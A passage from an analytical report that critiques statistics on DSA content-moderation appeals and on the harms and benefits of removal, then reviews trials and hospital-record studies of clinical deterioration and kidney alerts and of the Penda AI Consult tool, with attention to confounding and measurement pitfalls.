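In another 7,378 cases, 72% of all the Appeals Centre's decisions, the platform did not send the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. These default rulings penalise the platform for not cooperating, and nobody has examined whether the original decisions were right.

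Counting default rulings as errors makes platforms look much worse. The Appeals Centre ruled against platforms in 88% of all its decisions but in 59% of those it could examine. At User Rights, platforms lost 84.4% of all concluded proceedings but 72.1% of those with a full legal review. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that platforms lost 85.5% of outside disputes in the second half of 2025. Default rulings probably explain more of that high rate than the two explanations it suggests, which are that stronger cases may reach this stage or that platforms review their own decisions leniently.

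Suspended users fare worst, because the Appeals Centre can rarely examine their cases. More than 14,000 people asked it to review a suspension. Over 5,000 of these requests were within its scope, but it could examine fewer than 150 of them, or less than 3%. Most of the gap is due to Meta, which sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The Appeals Centre asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension. According to its report, they sometimes reply that they cannot find it or send something of little use, such as the user's profile text.

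The 35% reversal rate for suspensions therefore rests on cases that could be decided only because a platform supplied the evidence. If platforms find it easier to produce the offending post when there clearly was one, the other suspensions may include more mistakes. Equally, the other suspensions may be no different, and their records may just be scattered across old systems. By the same arithmetic as before, the share of wrongful suspensions among the 5,000 could be anywhere from about 1% to 98%.

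A favourable ruling does not always change anything for the user. Eder and colleagues found that in nearly 90% of cases TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights had recommended, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Of the complainants in dispute with TikTok, 69% got what they wanted, compared with under 7% of those in dispute with Meta.

Three of the article's co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and the other two for User Rights, so all of them gain if platforms take outside disputes more seriously. Tech Policy Press (2025) reports that the Appeals Centre started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, a review panel that Meta created and funded. But the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, carried out externally and published in November 2026, points to the same weaknesses.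 It lists the exchange of case information and the implementation of rulings among five problem areas.

### Hate speech that platforms left up

Disputes over posts that stayed up are the closest the appeals system has to complaints from the people moderation should protect. The Appeals Centre examined 1,433 decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported as hate speech and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. It disagreed with 83% of TikTok's decisions, 74% of Instagram's, 61% of Facebook's and 58% of YouTube's.

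The 70% figure can't be applied to hate speech reports in general, because campaigners chose many of the disputed posts. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, supplied more than 1,000 of the disputes the Appeals Centre examined over posts that platforms had left up. These organisations know the rules and presumably chose posts that clearly broke them. Such choices have a large effect on the rate. The Appeals Centre overturned the platform in 84% of disputes from the Slovak group, digiQ, and in 64% of those from the Polish group.

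The cases still show that platforms leave up a lot of content that an independent reviewer thinks breaks the platforms' own rules. Most of digiQ's disputes concerned posts in Slovak, which the platforms' automated filters had either missed or never assessed. This is useful to a developer because a classifier with high recall overall can miss almost all the violating posts in a small language. The common reporting format calls for results in each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram supplied all of them.

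The rulings have protected few people so far. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three groups and knows of only a handful that a platform carried out. In March 2026 another organisation disputed hundreds of racist comments on Instagram about a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. By the time of its report, the Appeals Centre had examined 20 of them and found that all broke Meta's rules, but several were still online.

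### Whether removal protects anyone

Even perfect appeals and audits would only establish which posts broke the rules. Removing those posts helped other people only if those people were better off than they would have been had the posts stayed up.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, a 2023 paper by Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West, used 412 million Facebook comments to estimate how automated moderation affected the discussions that followed. Facebook's software deleted or hid a comment when its score passed a cut-off. Comments just above and just below the cut-off are nearly the same, so the discussions that follow them can be compared almost as if the software had chosen at random which comments to remove. The method adjusts for comments that were not deleted despite a high score.

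When a comment was deleted from a discussion that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, people broke the rules less often in the rest of that discussion, including participants who hadn't lost a comment. The person whose comment was deleted also broke fewer rules afterwards, and this effect outlasted any drop in how much they commented. Hiding a comment instead of deleting it had little or no measurable effect.

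This is better evidence of benefit to third parties than any reversal rate, because it includes a counterfactual. But the researchers measured rule-breaking by counting the later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, which is a proxy for what readers experienced. The comparison also shows only the effect of deleting comments near the cut-off. The worst comments, where removal might help most, have no nearly identical comments that stayed up. The result is also dated, because the comments are from before the DSA's appeal rules applied to Facebook.

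A newer experiment measured effects on readers directly. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random selection of volunteers for six weeks. Those volunteers spent less time on the platforms than the others did, and what they wrote became less toxic. The second result suggests that people outside the experiment also benefited, by receiving fewer insults from the volunteers, which no appeal could reveal.

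It is less clear whether the volunteers were better off. Spending less time on a platform could mean they had escaped something unpleasant or were bored, and the researchers conclude that engagement and wellbeing do not necessarily change together. The extension also hid posts only from the volunteer using it. A platform that deletes a post hides it from everyone, including people who would have answered it, and may provoke its author into posting it again.

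Timing probably matters as much as accuracy. In 2025, Bao Tran Truong and colleagues simulated how illegal posts spread, using real data on how long platforms take to remove them. In the simulation, removing a post within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw it, while long delays made removal nearly useless. The exact effects depend on the model's assumptions, but most posts get most of their views early.

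In the second half of 2025, the median age of posts when Pinterest acted against them was 372 days. An old picture can still turn up in searches, so acting against it may protect someone. But a removal after a year counts the same in the published totals as one after a minute, and if the user does not appeal, it looks equally successful.

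## Controlled trials of automated alerts about hospital patients

Many hospitals use software that scores patients' records and warns staff when a patient seems to be getting worse. The patient is the third party, and the doctor or nurse who sees the alert is the recipient. Hospitals record whether each patient lived or died, so researchers can measure the outcome itself instead of a proxy. In several large trials, researchers randomly chose which patients' staff would see the alerts. The results range from a third fewer deaths to no overall benefit and possible harm.

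### Computing every alert but showing only some

A trial of an alert usually goes like this:

1. The software scores every eligible patient.
2. Chance decides whether staff see the alerts about her. If not, the software only logs them, as *silent alerts*.
3. Staff treat everyone as they think best.
4. Researchers compare the outcomes of everyone in the two groups.

Patients who set off an alert are sicker than those who don't, so comparing the two groups would make almost any alert look harmful. Silent alerts, which the system records but doesn't show to doctors, allow a fair comparison among patients who set off the same alert. The outcomes of patients with silent alerts show, at least on average, what would have happened to the other patients if their doctors hadn't seen a warning.

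The comparison has to include patients whose doctors ignored the alert. Suppose 10% of patients die without an alert and 8% die if a doctor reads it, but doctors read only half of the alerts. The death rate in the alert group will then be 9%. A hospital deciding whether to install the software needs this figure, because its doctors will ignore some alerts too.

Grouping patients by whether staff responded to an alert can show a benefit that isn't there. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised trial from January 2026, covered 2,906 patients who had set off an alert. It compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest, whom it labelled "usual care". Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the first group (1.06% against 2.07%, or about 15 arrests against 31). But a patient whose heart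 stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, would presumably be counted as usual care, and a few such patients could account for much of the difference. Staff may also respond fastest to patients they think they can save.

The simplest design randomises individual patients. But a doctor who treats both groups may learn from the alerts about some patients and apply the lesson to the rest, which makes the alerts look less useful than they are. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of learning with a tool that checks clinicians' notes at a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Among clinicians who saw the tool's warnings, the share of visits that began with a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% over eleven weeks. Among colleagues who were not shown the warnings, it stayed between 45% and 50%.

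Researchers therefore often randomise whole wards or clinicians. This costs statistical power, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits and so tell researchers less than the same number of unrelated patients would. If *N* is the number of patients, *m* the number per ward, and *ρ* the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards, then roughly:

**Effective number of patients = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

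For example, a trial with 60,000 patients on 74 wards has about 811 patients per ward. If *ρ* is 0.001, the trial provides about as much information as 33,000 independent patients would, and if *ρ* is 0.01, only about as much as 6,600. With few wards, one group can also easily end up with more of the sickest patients by chance.

### Fewer deaths on wards with CONCERN

CONCERN is an early warning system based on how nurses keep records. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on the patient more often and write more notes than the rules require, sometimes before the patient's vital signs change. The software turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly, on the patient list that the whole care team sees after logging in. The icon does not interrupt anyone or require a response.

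Two health systems in the north-eastern United States each tested the CONCERN Early Warning System for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, report that 37 wards were randomly assigned to show the system's icon and 37 not to. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

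| | Wards with CONCERN | Wards without |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths counted | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) |

Out of 10,000 patients, about 95 would die without CONCERN and 55 with it. That is 40 fewer deaths, or one fewer for every 250 patients, the figure NEJM Clinician gives in its summary of the trial.

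These crude figures overstate CONCERN's benefit. By chance, the wards without it included 12 intensive care units and the wards with it only 9, so the wards without it probably had more patients who were likely to die. The researchers adjusted for time in intensive care, age, other illnesses and a few other factors. The crude death rate was 42% lower with CONCERN, while the adjusted risk was 35.6% lower, with a 95% range from 22% to 47%. Applied to the 95 deaths, the adjusted figure gives one death averted for about every 300 patients, with a range of about 225 to 475. For sepsis, adjustment shrank the reduction from 22% to 7.5%. Because adjustment made that much difference, some of the remaining gap may come from differences that nobody measured.

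The way the researchers counted deaths could also have made CONCERN look more effective. They counted a death only if it was the first bad event of a patient's stay, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there is not among the 181 or the 265. By the adjusted figures, CONCERN averted about 100 deaths and led to about 100 extra transfers to intensive care. If 20 of those extra patients later died there, CONCERN would have averted closer to 80 deaths, which would still be a large benefit.

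A harder problem to size is that the trial left out patients with a do-not-resuscitate order if staff had recorded it before any of these events. A red icon may lead a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient. Her death would then drop out of the count, although it would have stayed in on a ward without the icon. Shorter stays could have a similar effect, because deaths after discharge do not count either. Average stays were 157.9 hours with CONCERN and 172.7 without, a difference of 8.6%. (The preprint gives the reduction as 11.2%, which does not match its own averages.)

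Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reported that CONCERN "reduced the risk of death by over 35%". The trial assigned 74 wards at random, so the benefit is likely real, but its size is less certain than that statement suggests.

Another passive display, tested at the University of Virginia, did not have this effect. It used continuous signals from bedside monitors to estimate the risk that a heart patient was about to deteriorate, so that staff could spot patients in time to avoid emergency transfers to intensive care. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) explained this before the trial began. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, February 2026) covered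 10,422 hospital visits and found that showing staff the display did not change the main outcome.

### Warnings from heart tracings

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a program that uses an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate how likely a patient is to die soon. The trial included 39 physicians and 15,965 patients in Taiwan. If a patient in the alert group had a high-risk tracing, their physician received a report and a warning message.

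Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The 95% range for the relative reduction in risk runs from 1% to 30%, so the effect could be very small. This outcome is easier to trust than CONCERN's because it counts deaths from any cause, regardless of what else happened to the patient first.

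Most patients in the alert group never set off an alert. The program sent one only if a patient's score exceeded the 95th percentile of a reference population, and about 10% of the hospital's emergency patients and inpatients scored that high. If all the benefit came from these high-scoring patients, the program averted one death for about every 14 alerts. The trial's results support this reading, since the risk of death fell by 31% among patients with high-risk tracings, who also received more intensive care.

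One secondary result looks too good. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart causes, compared with 2.4% in the control group. If about 800 patients in each group were high-risk, that is roughly 2 deaths compared with 19, so reclassifying a few deaths would change the result a lot. The researchers say they do not fully know how the alerts reduced mortality. Several of them may earn money if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the program.

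### Kidney alerts and the deaths at two hospitals

*Acute kidney injury*, a sudden loss of kidney function, causes no symptoms of its own, so doctors often miss it, and many hospitals have installed alerts for it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested one on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The alert applied a fixed rule to blood tests and did not use machine learning, but the patients' outcomes are useful evidence for any developer of alerts.

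The alert appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the patient's chart. Once that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, it stopped appearing for 48 hours. The researchers randomised patients, not staff, because many people care for each inpatient. Alerts for a typical patient reached seven of them. The researchers looked for signs that staff were learning from the alerts over time and found none.

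Staff did act on the alerts, though only slightly more often than without them:

| | With alert | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury recorded in the patient's problem list | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Intravenous fluids ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% |

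The fourth row shows the trial's main outcome, and its 95% range rules out a reduction in risk of more than about 7%. A hospital that looked only at the first three rows would have judged the alert a modest success.

Results differed among the six hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without (8.6%). If the alerts had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000. The death rate without alerts matched these hospitals' rate two years earlier, so the control group's low rate was not just luck.

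There are also good reasons to be cautious about the apparent harm at the two non-teaching hospitals. The researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, but they split them into teaching and non-teaching after seeing the data, and splitting data in enough ways will produce some alarming differences by chance. Adjusting for how ill the patients were lowered the increase in the risk of death from 82% to 58%. The two non-teaching hospitals had about 27 more deaths with alerts than expected from their control groups' death rate, and the four teaching hospitals had about 27 fewer. If the alerts did cause the extra deaths, they may also have saved a similar number of people at the teaching hospitals, although the evidence for that is weaker. Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating" and say it is too early to blame the lack of teaching.

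The researchers also could not explain the difference. Too much fluid seemed a likely cause, since it can strain the heart and lungs, but the difference remained after accounting for fluids. It also remained after accounting for medicines, kidney consultations, the type of staff who saw the alert, and the number of other alerts they were getting. The remaining possibilities are hard to test. Alerts may have distracted staff from something more urgent, or pushed them to act when waiting was better. Larger hospitals may have more safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch the resulting mistakes.

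The later *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but they were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury and with more dialysis. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a set of recommended treatments in a randomised trial of 2,208 patients at a university hospital in Nanjing. Staff diagnosed and treated more kidney injury, but the patients did no better. These results confirm that kidney alerts change care more reliably than they help patients. They do not show whether alerts are dangerous in non-teaching hospitals, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between teaching and non-teaching hospitals.

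An independent board conducted four interim reviews of the Wilson trial's data, but it pooled the data from all six hospitals, so gains at some offset losses at others. The patients did not know they were in a trial, because ethics boards had waived consent on the assumption that an alert carried minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues concluded that this assumption "proved incorrect".

### AI Consult in Nairobi

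Penda Health, the chain of clinics in Nairobi, treats outpatients, so its patients die much less often than hospital patients do. But its two tests of the same AI tool are useful to compare, because the first mainly measured clinicians' errors, the second measured patients' health, and the results differed.

The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes at several points during a visit. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to follow it.

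In the 2025 study, which covered nearly 40,000 visits, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI, which paid for the study and took part in the analysis, put these two figures first in its announcement.

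The raters saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, and a well-documented visit may look better even if the treatment is the same. The raters also agreed with each other only slightly more often than expected by chance. Blinding should keep such disagreement from favouring either group, but it can't correct for the difference in note length.

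Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visit, but about 60% did not answer. Of those who did, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Feeling better is also an imperfect measure. Patients who had received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who had received only suitable ones (7.9% against 12.3%), probably because many people want a prescription whether or not they need it.

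A larger effort to measure patients' health followed within days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The researchers lost track of only 90 of about 9,700 patients. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

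Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group than in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a 95% range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction can reverse because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the software, the AI group's overall result will look worse than it should. The estimate favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics.

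The researchers conclude that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest. Their best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial was too small to tell whether the benefit exists. If the best estimate is right, the tool would prevent one failure for every 200 patients. At four cents per patient for the model, that is about $8 in computing per failure prevented, so even a modest benefit could be well worth having.

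Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how often a rated error leads to a treatment failure. In the first, about 7 fewer visits per 100 had a treatment error. In the second, at most 1.3 fewer patients per 100 had a treatment failure, and the best estimate is 0.5. If the tool averted as many errors in the second study as in the first, no more than about one in five of those errors would have led to a failure within two weeks, and probably nearer one in fourteen. A developer who reported only errors averted would mostly be counting errors that do patients no visible harm in that time.

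### Why similar alerts give different results

| Trial | How the alert reached staff | Main result, with alert against without |
|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Coloured icon, no response needed | Deaths 0.55% against 0.95% |
| Keim-Malpass and colleagues | Risk display, no response needed | No change |
| Lin and colleagues | Report and warning message to the physician | Deaths within 90 days 3.6% against 4.3% |
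| Wilson and colleagues | Pop-up, repeated until staff agreed or disagreed | Kidney injury worse, dialysis or death 21.3% against 20.9% |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Pop-up for serious warnings, with a required click | Treatment failure 2.2% against 2.0%, reversed after adjustment |

Forcing staff to respond does not seem to make alerts effective. The clearest fall in deaths came from an icon that staff could ignore, and the most insistent pop-up had no overall benefit. A required click doesn't show that staff acted on the alert, and none of these alerts required them to change the treatment.

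Staff may not act on the alerts they receive. During the first month of Penda's 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult left serious warnings unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster, appointed experienced users to coach the others, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been due to chance, to 13%. In the later trial, which added no incentives, clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of 1,000 serious warnings that experts reviewed, although the experts considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. This may partly explain why patients did not clearly benefit.

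Another likely factor is whether the alert gives staff new information. CONCERN brought nurses' worry to doctors who might not have noticed it, and the heart program picked up patterns that a physician reading the same tracing could miss. The kidney alert repeated a blood result already in the chart. The Virginia display drew on bedside monitors that staff were already watching, although it combined their signals in a way no person could.

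Staff also need an effective way to respond to an alert. A deteriorating patient can go to intensive care, and in both trials with fewer deaths, the alerts led to more intensive care admissions. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment. Wilson and colleagues point to a more successful programme for children that names the drugs harming the kidneys, which a doctor can stop. Their own alert went only to people who could write orders, so nurses and pharmacists, who might have used it well, did not see it.

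How much an alert can help also depends on how good care is without it. Penda already audits its clinicians' work and gives them feedback, so the same tool might do more good at a clinic that doesn't. These explanations fit the five trials, but with so few trials many others could too, particularly since the patients and outcomes also differ. A better test would randomise staff at the same hospital to different versions of one alert, such as an icon or a pop-up.

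### What the trials miss

Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that Njeri, a clinician at Penda, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Njeri credits AI Consult and says that on any other day she would have missed the sound and sent the child home. Her account is consistent with the trial's result. Five fewer failures per 1,000 patients would mean about 23 fewer among the 4,693 in the AI group, and this child could be one of those cases. A defect that needs surgery months later also might not count as a treatment failure within 14 days. But the story can't resolve the uncertainty about the average effect, because nobody writes about the patient whose clinician followed a bad warning. Experts reviewed 1,000 warnings and found advice they considered unsafe or inappropriate to some degree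 in 42 of them.

Rare harms are the hardest to detect. Only 31 patients in the Penda trial died or went to hospital, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group. The researchers cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. This trial would almost certainly have missed a tool causing one extra death per 5,000 patients, which would be about 80 deaths a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

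A trial's results can also make a transfer of benefit look like a gain. For example, two patients may need a hospital's one free intensive care bed, one on a ward with alerts and the other on a ward without. The alert gets the first patient into the bed sooner, so she lives and the other patient dies. Without the alert, the other patient would have lived and she would have died. The trial records a death averted, although the alert did not change the total number of deaths. This may have happened to some extent in CONCERN, because its two groups shared hospitals and its icon led to more transfers. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid the problem, but a trial would need many of them.

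Extra staff time can spill over in the same way, though the effect is milder. In Penda's first study, the typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without. If every visit took 3.4 minutes longer, 20 patients would take up an extra 68 minutes of a clinician's day, and patients in both groups would wait longer. In the later trial, the typical visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the earlier difference may have been temporary or due to how the first study measured time.

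A trial also tests one version of the software. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o as it was in May 2025, and much more capable models had replaced it by the time their results came out 13 months later. A newer model might give better advice, but it might also make different mistakes, and clinicians would have to relearn when to ignore it.

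## Hospital records after an alert is in use

Few hospitals run a trial before they switch on an alert. Most wait some months, then use their routine records to compare patients from before and after. This is cheap and covers every patient. But hospitals change in other ways over the same months, and once staff respond to an alert, the records no longer show what would have happened to patients without it.

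Researchers have studied one popular alert, the Epic Deterioration Index, in two different ways. The index comes with patient-record software from Epic Systems, which has about 44% of the US market for acute-care hospitals, according to *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026). Every 15 minutes, the index turns 31 items from a patient's record, including vital signs, blood results and nurses' assessments, into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk that the patient will soon need emergency help or intensive care, or will die.

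### A fall in deaths at 11 hospitals

In July 2026 the journal *NEJM AI* published a study of the index at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. When a patient's score passed 60, the software sent a message to the phones of the rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to patients in trouble on ordinary wards. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, announced these results for 23,132 high-risk patients:

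| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Rapid response team activated | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for differences in risk between the patients, so the adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit. From a starting death rate of 23.1%, an 18% fall in the odds gives a rate of about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, compared with 4.5 fewer before adjustment. In *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, Pennic (2026) describes the adjusted result as an 18% reduction in mortality, but the risk of death fell by only about 14%.

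Several other things could explain part of the fall. The hospitals were changing their whole record system at about the same time. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, the index launched across the group in March 2024, and the move to Epic's software was due to finish that October. New record software changes what staff write down and notice, even without an alert. Treatments, staffing and waves of infection also change from year to year.

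The mix of high-risk patients may have changed too. Suppose 1,000 patients used to pass a score of 60 in a given period, and 231 of them died. If nurses then record vital signs more often, another 330 milder cases might pass 60, with a death rate of 5%. About 248 of the 1,330 patients would die, so the death rate would fall from 23.1% to 18.6% even if the alert saved nobody. Risk adjustment should correct for some of this change, which may be why the estimate shrank.

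As in the CONCERN trial, the figure excludes deaths after discharge, so it would also fall if visits from the rapid response team led more dying patients to move to a hospice.

The extra visits can't easily account for the whole fall in deaths. Activations rose by about 12 per 100 high-risk stays. If 23% of those 12 patients would otherwise have died, saving all of them would prevent fewer than three deaths per 100 stays, which is less than the fall of 3.3. The teams may have gone to unusually sick patients, or reached others sooner than before. Otherwise, something besides the visits lowered the death rate.

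The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams. Which part worked may not matter to a hospital that copies the whole programme, but it matters to a developer who wants to know what the software contributed. The figure also pools all 11 hospitals, three of which were non-teaching. Wilson and colleagues found more deaths with kidney alerts at non-teaching hospitals, and a pooled result could hide a difference like that.

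RWJBarnabas had been making claims about the index since 2024. Six months after the full launch, it reported a 15% fall in deaths and about 100 lives saved. It also said that during the pilot, the death rate among patients transferred to intensive care had fallen by 27%. Transferring patients earlier, while they were less sick, would alone lower that rate.

### Patients just above and just below the threshold

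Stanford Hospital tested the same index on four general medical wards in 2021 and 2022. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and doctor and prompted them to meet briefly and go through a checklist of possible causes. The alert did not require any particular treatment.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, avoided comparing different years. They used the threshold itself, much as researchers had done with Facebook comments that scored just above or below the cut-off for deletion. A patient whose score peaks at 65.2 is hardly sicker than one whose score peaks at 64.8, but only the 65.2 sets off an alert. The method, called *regression discontinuity*, works like this:

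1. Take each patient's highest score during the stay, ignoring any scores after an emergency.
2. Keep the patients whose highest score was within 7 points of 65. This left 963 of the 9,938 patients.
3. Fit a line to the rate of emergencies among patients below 65, giving most weight to those closest to it, and fit another line to the patients at 65 or above.
4. Extend both lines to 65 and measure the gap between them. The gap is the estimated effect of the alert.

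An emergency meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. Emergencies were 10.4 percentage points less common with the alert (95% range 0.8 to 20.1). Deaths were 0.4 points less common (95% range 6.4 points fewer to 5.6 points more), so the study provides little evidence about whether the alert saved lives.

The comparison would fail if patients on the two sides of the threshold differed in other ways. Gallo and colleagues found no jump in age or earlier illnesses at the threshold score of 65, and no suspicious clustering of scores on one side. They also repeated the analysis with 1,731 patients whose scores the software had calculated but not shown to staff. In that group, the gap was 2.7 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

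The main result is still fragile. The 95% range included the possibility of no effect when the window was wider than 9 points on either side, and also when the researchers added deaths to the list of emergencies. The method also measures the effect only near the threshold. Of the 771 patients who reached 65, 421 went more than 7 points above it, so the comparison left out most patients with alert-level scores. An alert might do less good for a patient who scores 85, because her doctor can probably see that she is in danger.

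The two hospital groups also interpreted calls to the rapid response team in opposite ways. Stanford counted a call as a bad outcome that the alert should prevent, while RWJBarnabas expected the alert to help by prompting more calls. A developer who combined the two studies by counting calls would find that the index worked at one place and failed at the other. Deaths have the same meaning in both studies, and the results on deaths don't conflict, because Stanford's wide range includes both no effect and a fall as large as the one at RWJBarnabas.

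### CHARTWatch and the wards without it

Adding wards that never had the alert makes a before-and-after comparison stronger. A study of CHARTWatch, a warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, included such wards. CHARTWatch uses more than 100 items from a patient's record. After an alert, senior staff promptly assess the patient, and nurses then check on them every one to two hours.

Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared 9,626 patients on the general medicine ward from the 43 months before CHARTWatch with 4,023 from the 19 months with it. Unexpected deaths, which exclude those of patients in palliative care, fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. The University of Toronto reported the reduction in *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent*.

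The difference of half a percentage point amounts to about 20 deaths among the 4,023 patients. Allowing only for chance, the true difference could be anything from almost zero to about one point. The ward's patients may also have changed. Before CHARTWatch, 1,656 patients (17.2%) became high-risk during their stay, compared with 482 (12.0%) afterwards. The alert is very unlikely to have caused most of that drop, because it prompts staff to help only after a patient has become high-risk. The later patients were probably less ill to begin with, which would make CHARTWatch look better unless the researchers' adjustments fully allowed for it.

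The comparison group was 8,470 patients on specialist wards that did not use CHARTWatch. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, classes the design as *difference-in-differences*, which means subtracting the change on the comparison wards from the change on the ward with the alert. For example, if deaths on the specialist wards had also fallen by 0.2 points, only 0.3 of the 0.5 points would count as CHARTWatch's effect.

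The method assumes that deaths on both kinds of ward would have changed by the same amount without the alert. This is more plausible for two similar wards than for a general ward and, say, a kidney ward. The university announced the 26% figure without reporting how deaths changed on the comparison wards, so its headline compares one ward only with its own past. Excluding palliative patients causes the same problem as excluding patients with do-not-resuscitate orders did in the CONCERN trial, because an alert may itself prompt staff to start palliative care.

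### How a working alert comes to look inaccurate

Hospitals also use their records to check whether an alert's predictions are right, but an alert looks less accurate when staff respond to it and prevent the deterioration it predicted. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and staff prevent deterioration in half of those 40. The records then show 100 alerts and 20 deteriorations, so the alert's measured accuracy is 20%, although it would have been 40% if staff had not responded.

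In general, if *q* is the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate without help and *e* is the share of those whom the response saves:

**Measured accuracy = q × (1 − e)**

The records provide only the product, so they can't distinguish a good alert from a poor one:

| Alert | Would deteriorate without help | Saved by the response | Deteriorate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good alert, effective response | 40 of 100 | 20 | 20 |
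| Poor alert, useless response | 20 of 100 | 0 | 20 |

A manager who saw 20% in both cases might switch off both alerts, and then 20 more of every 100 patients the effective alert would have flagged would deteriorate.

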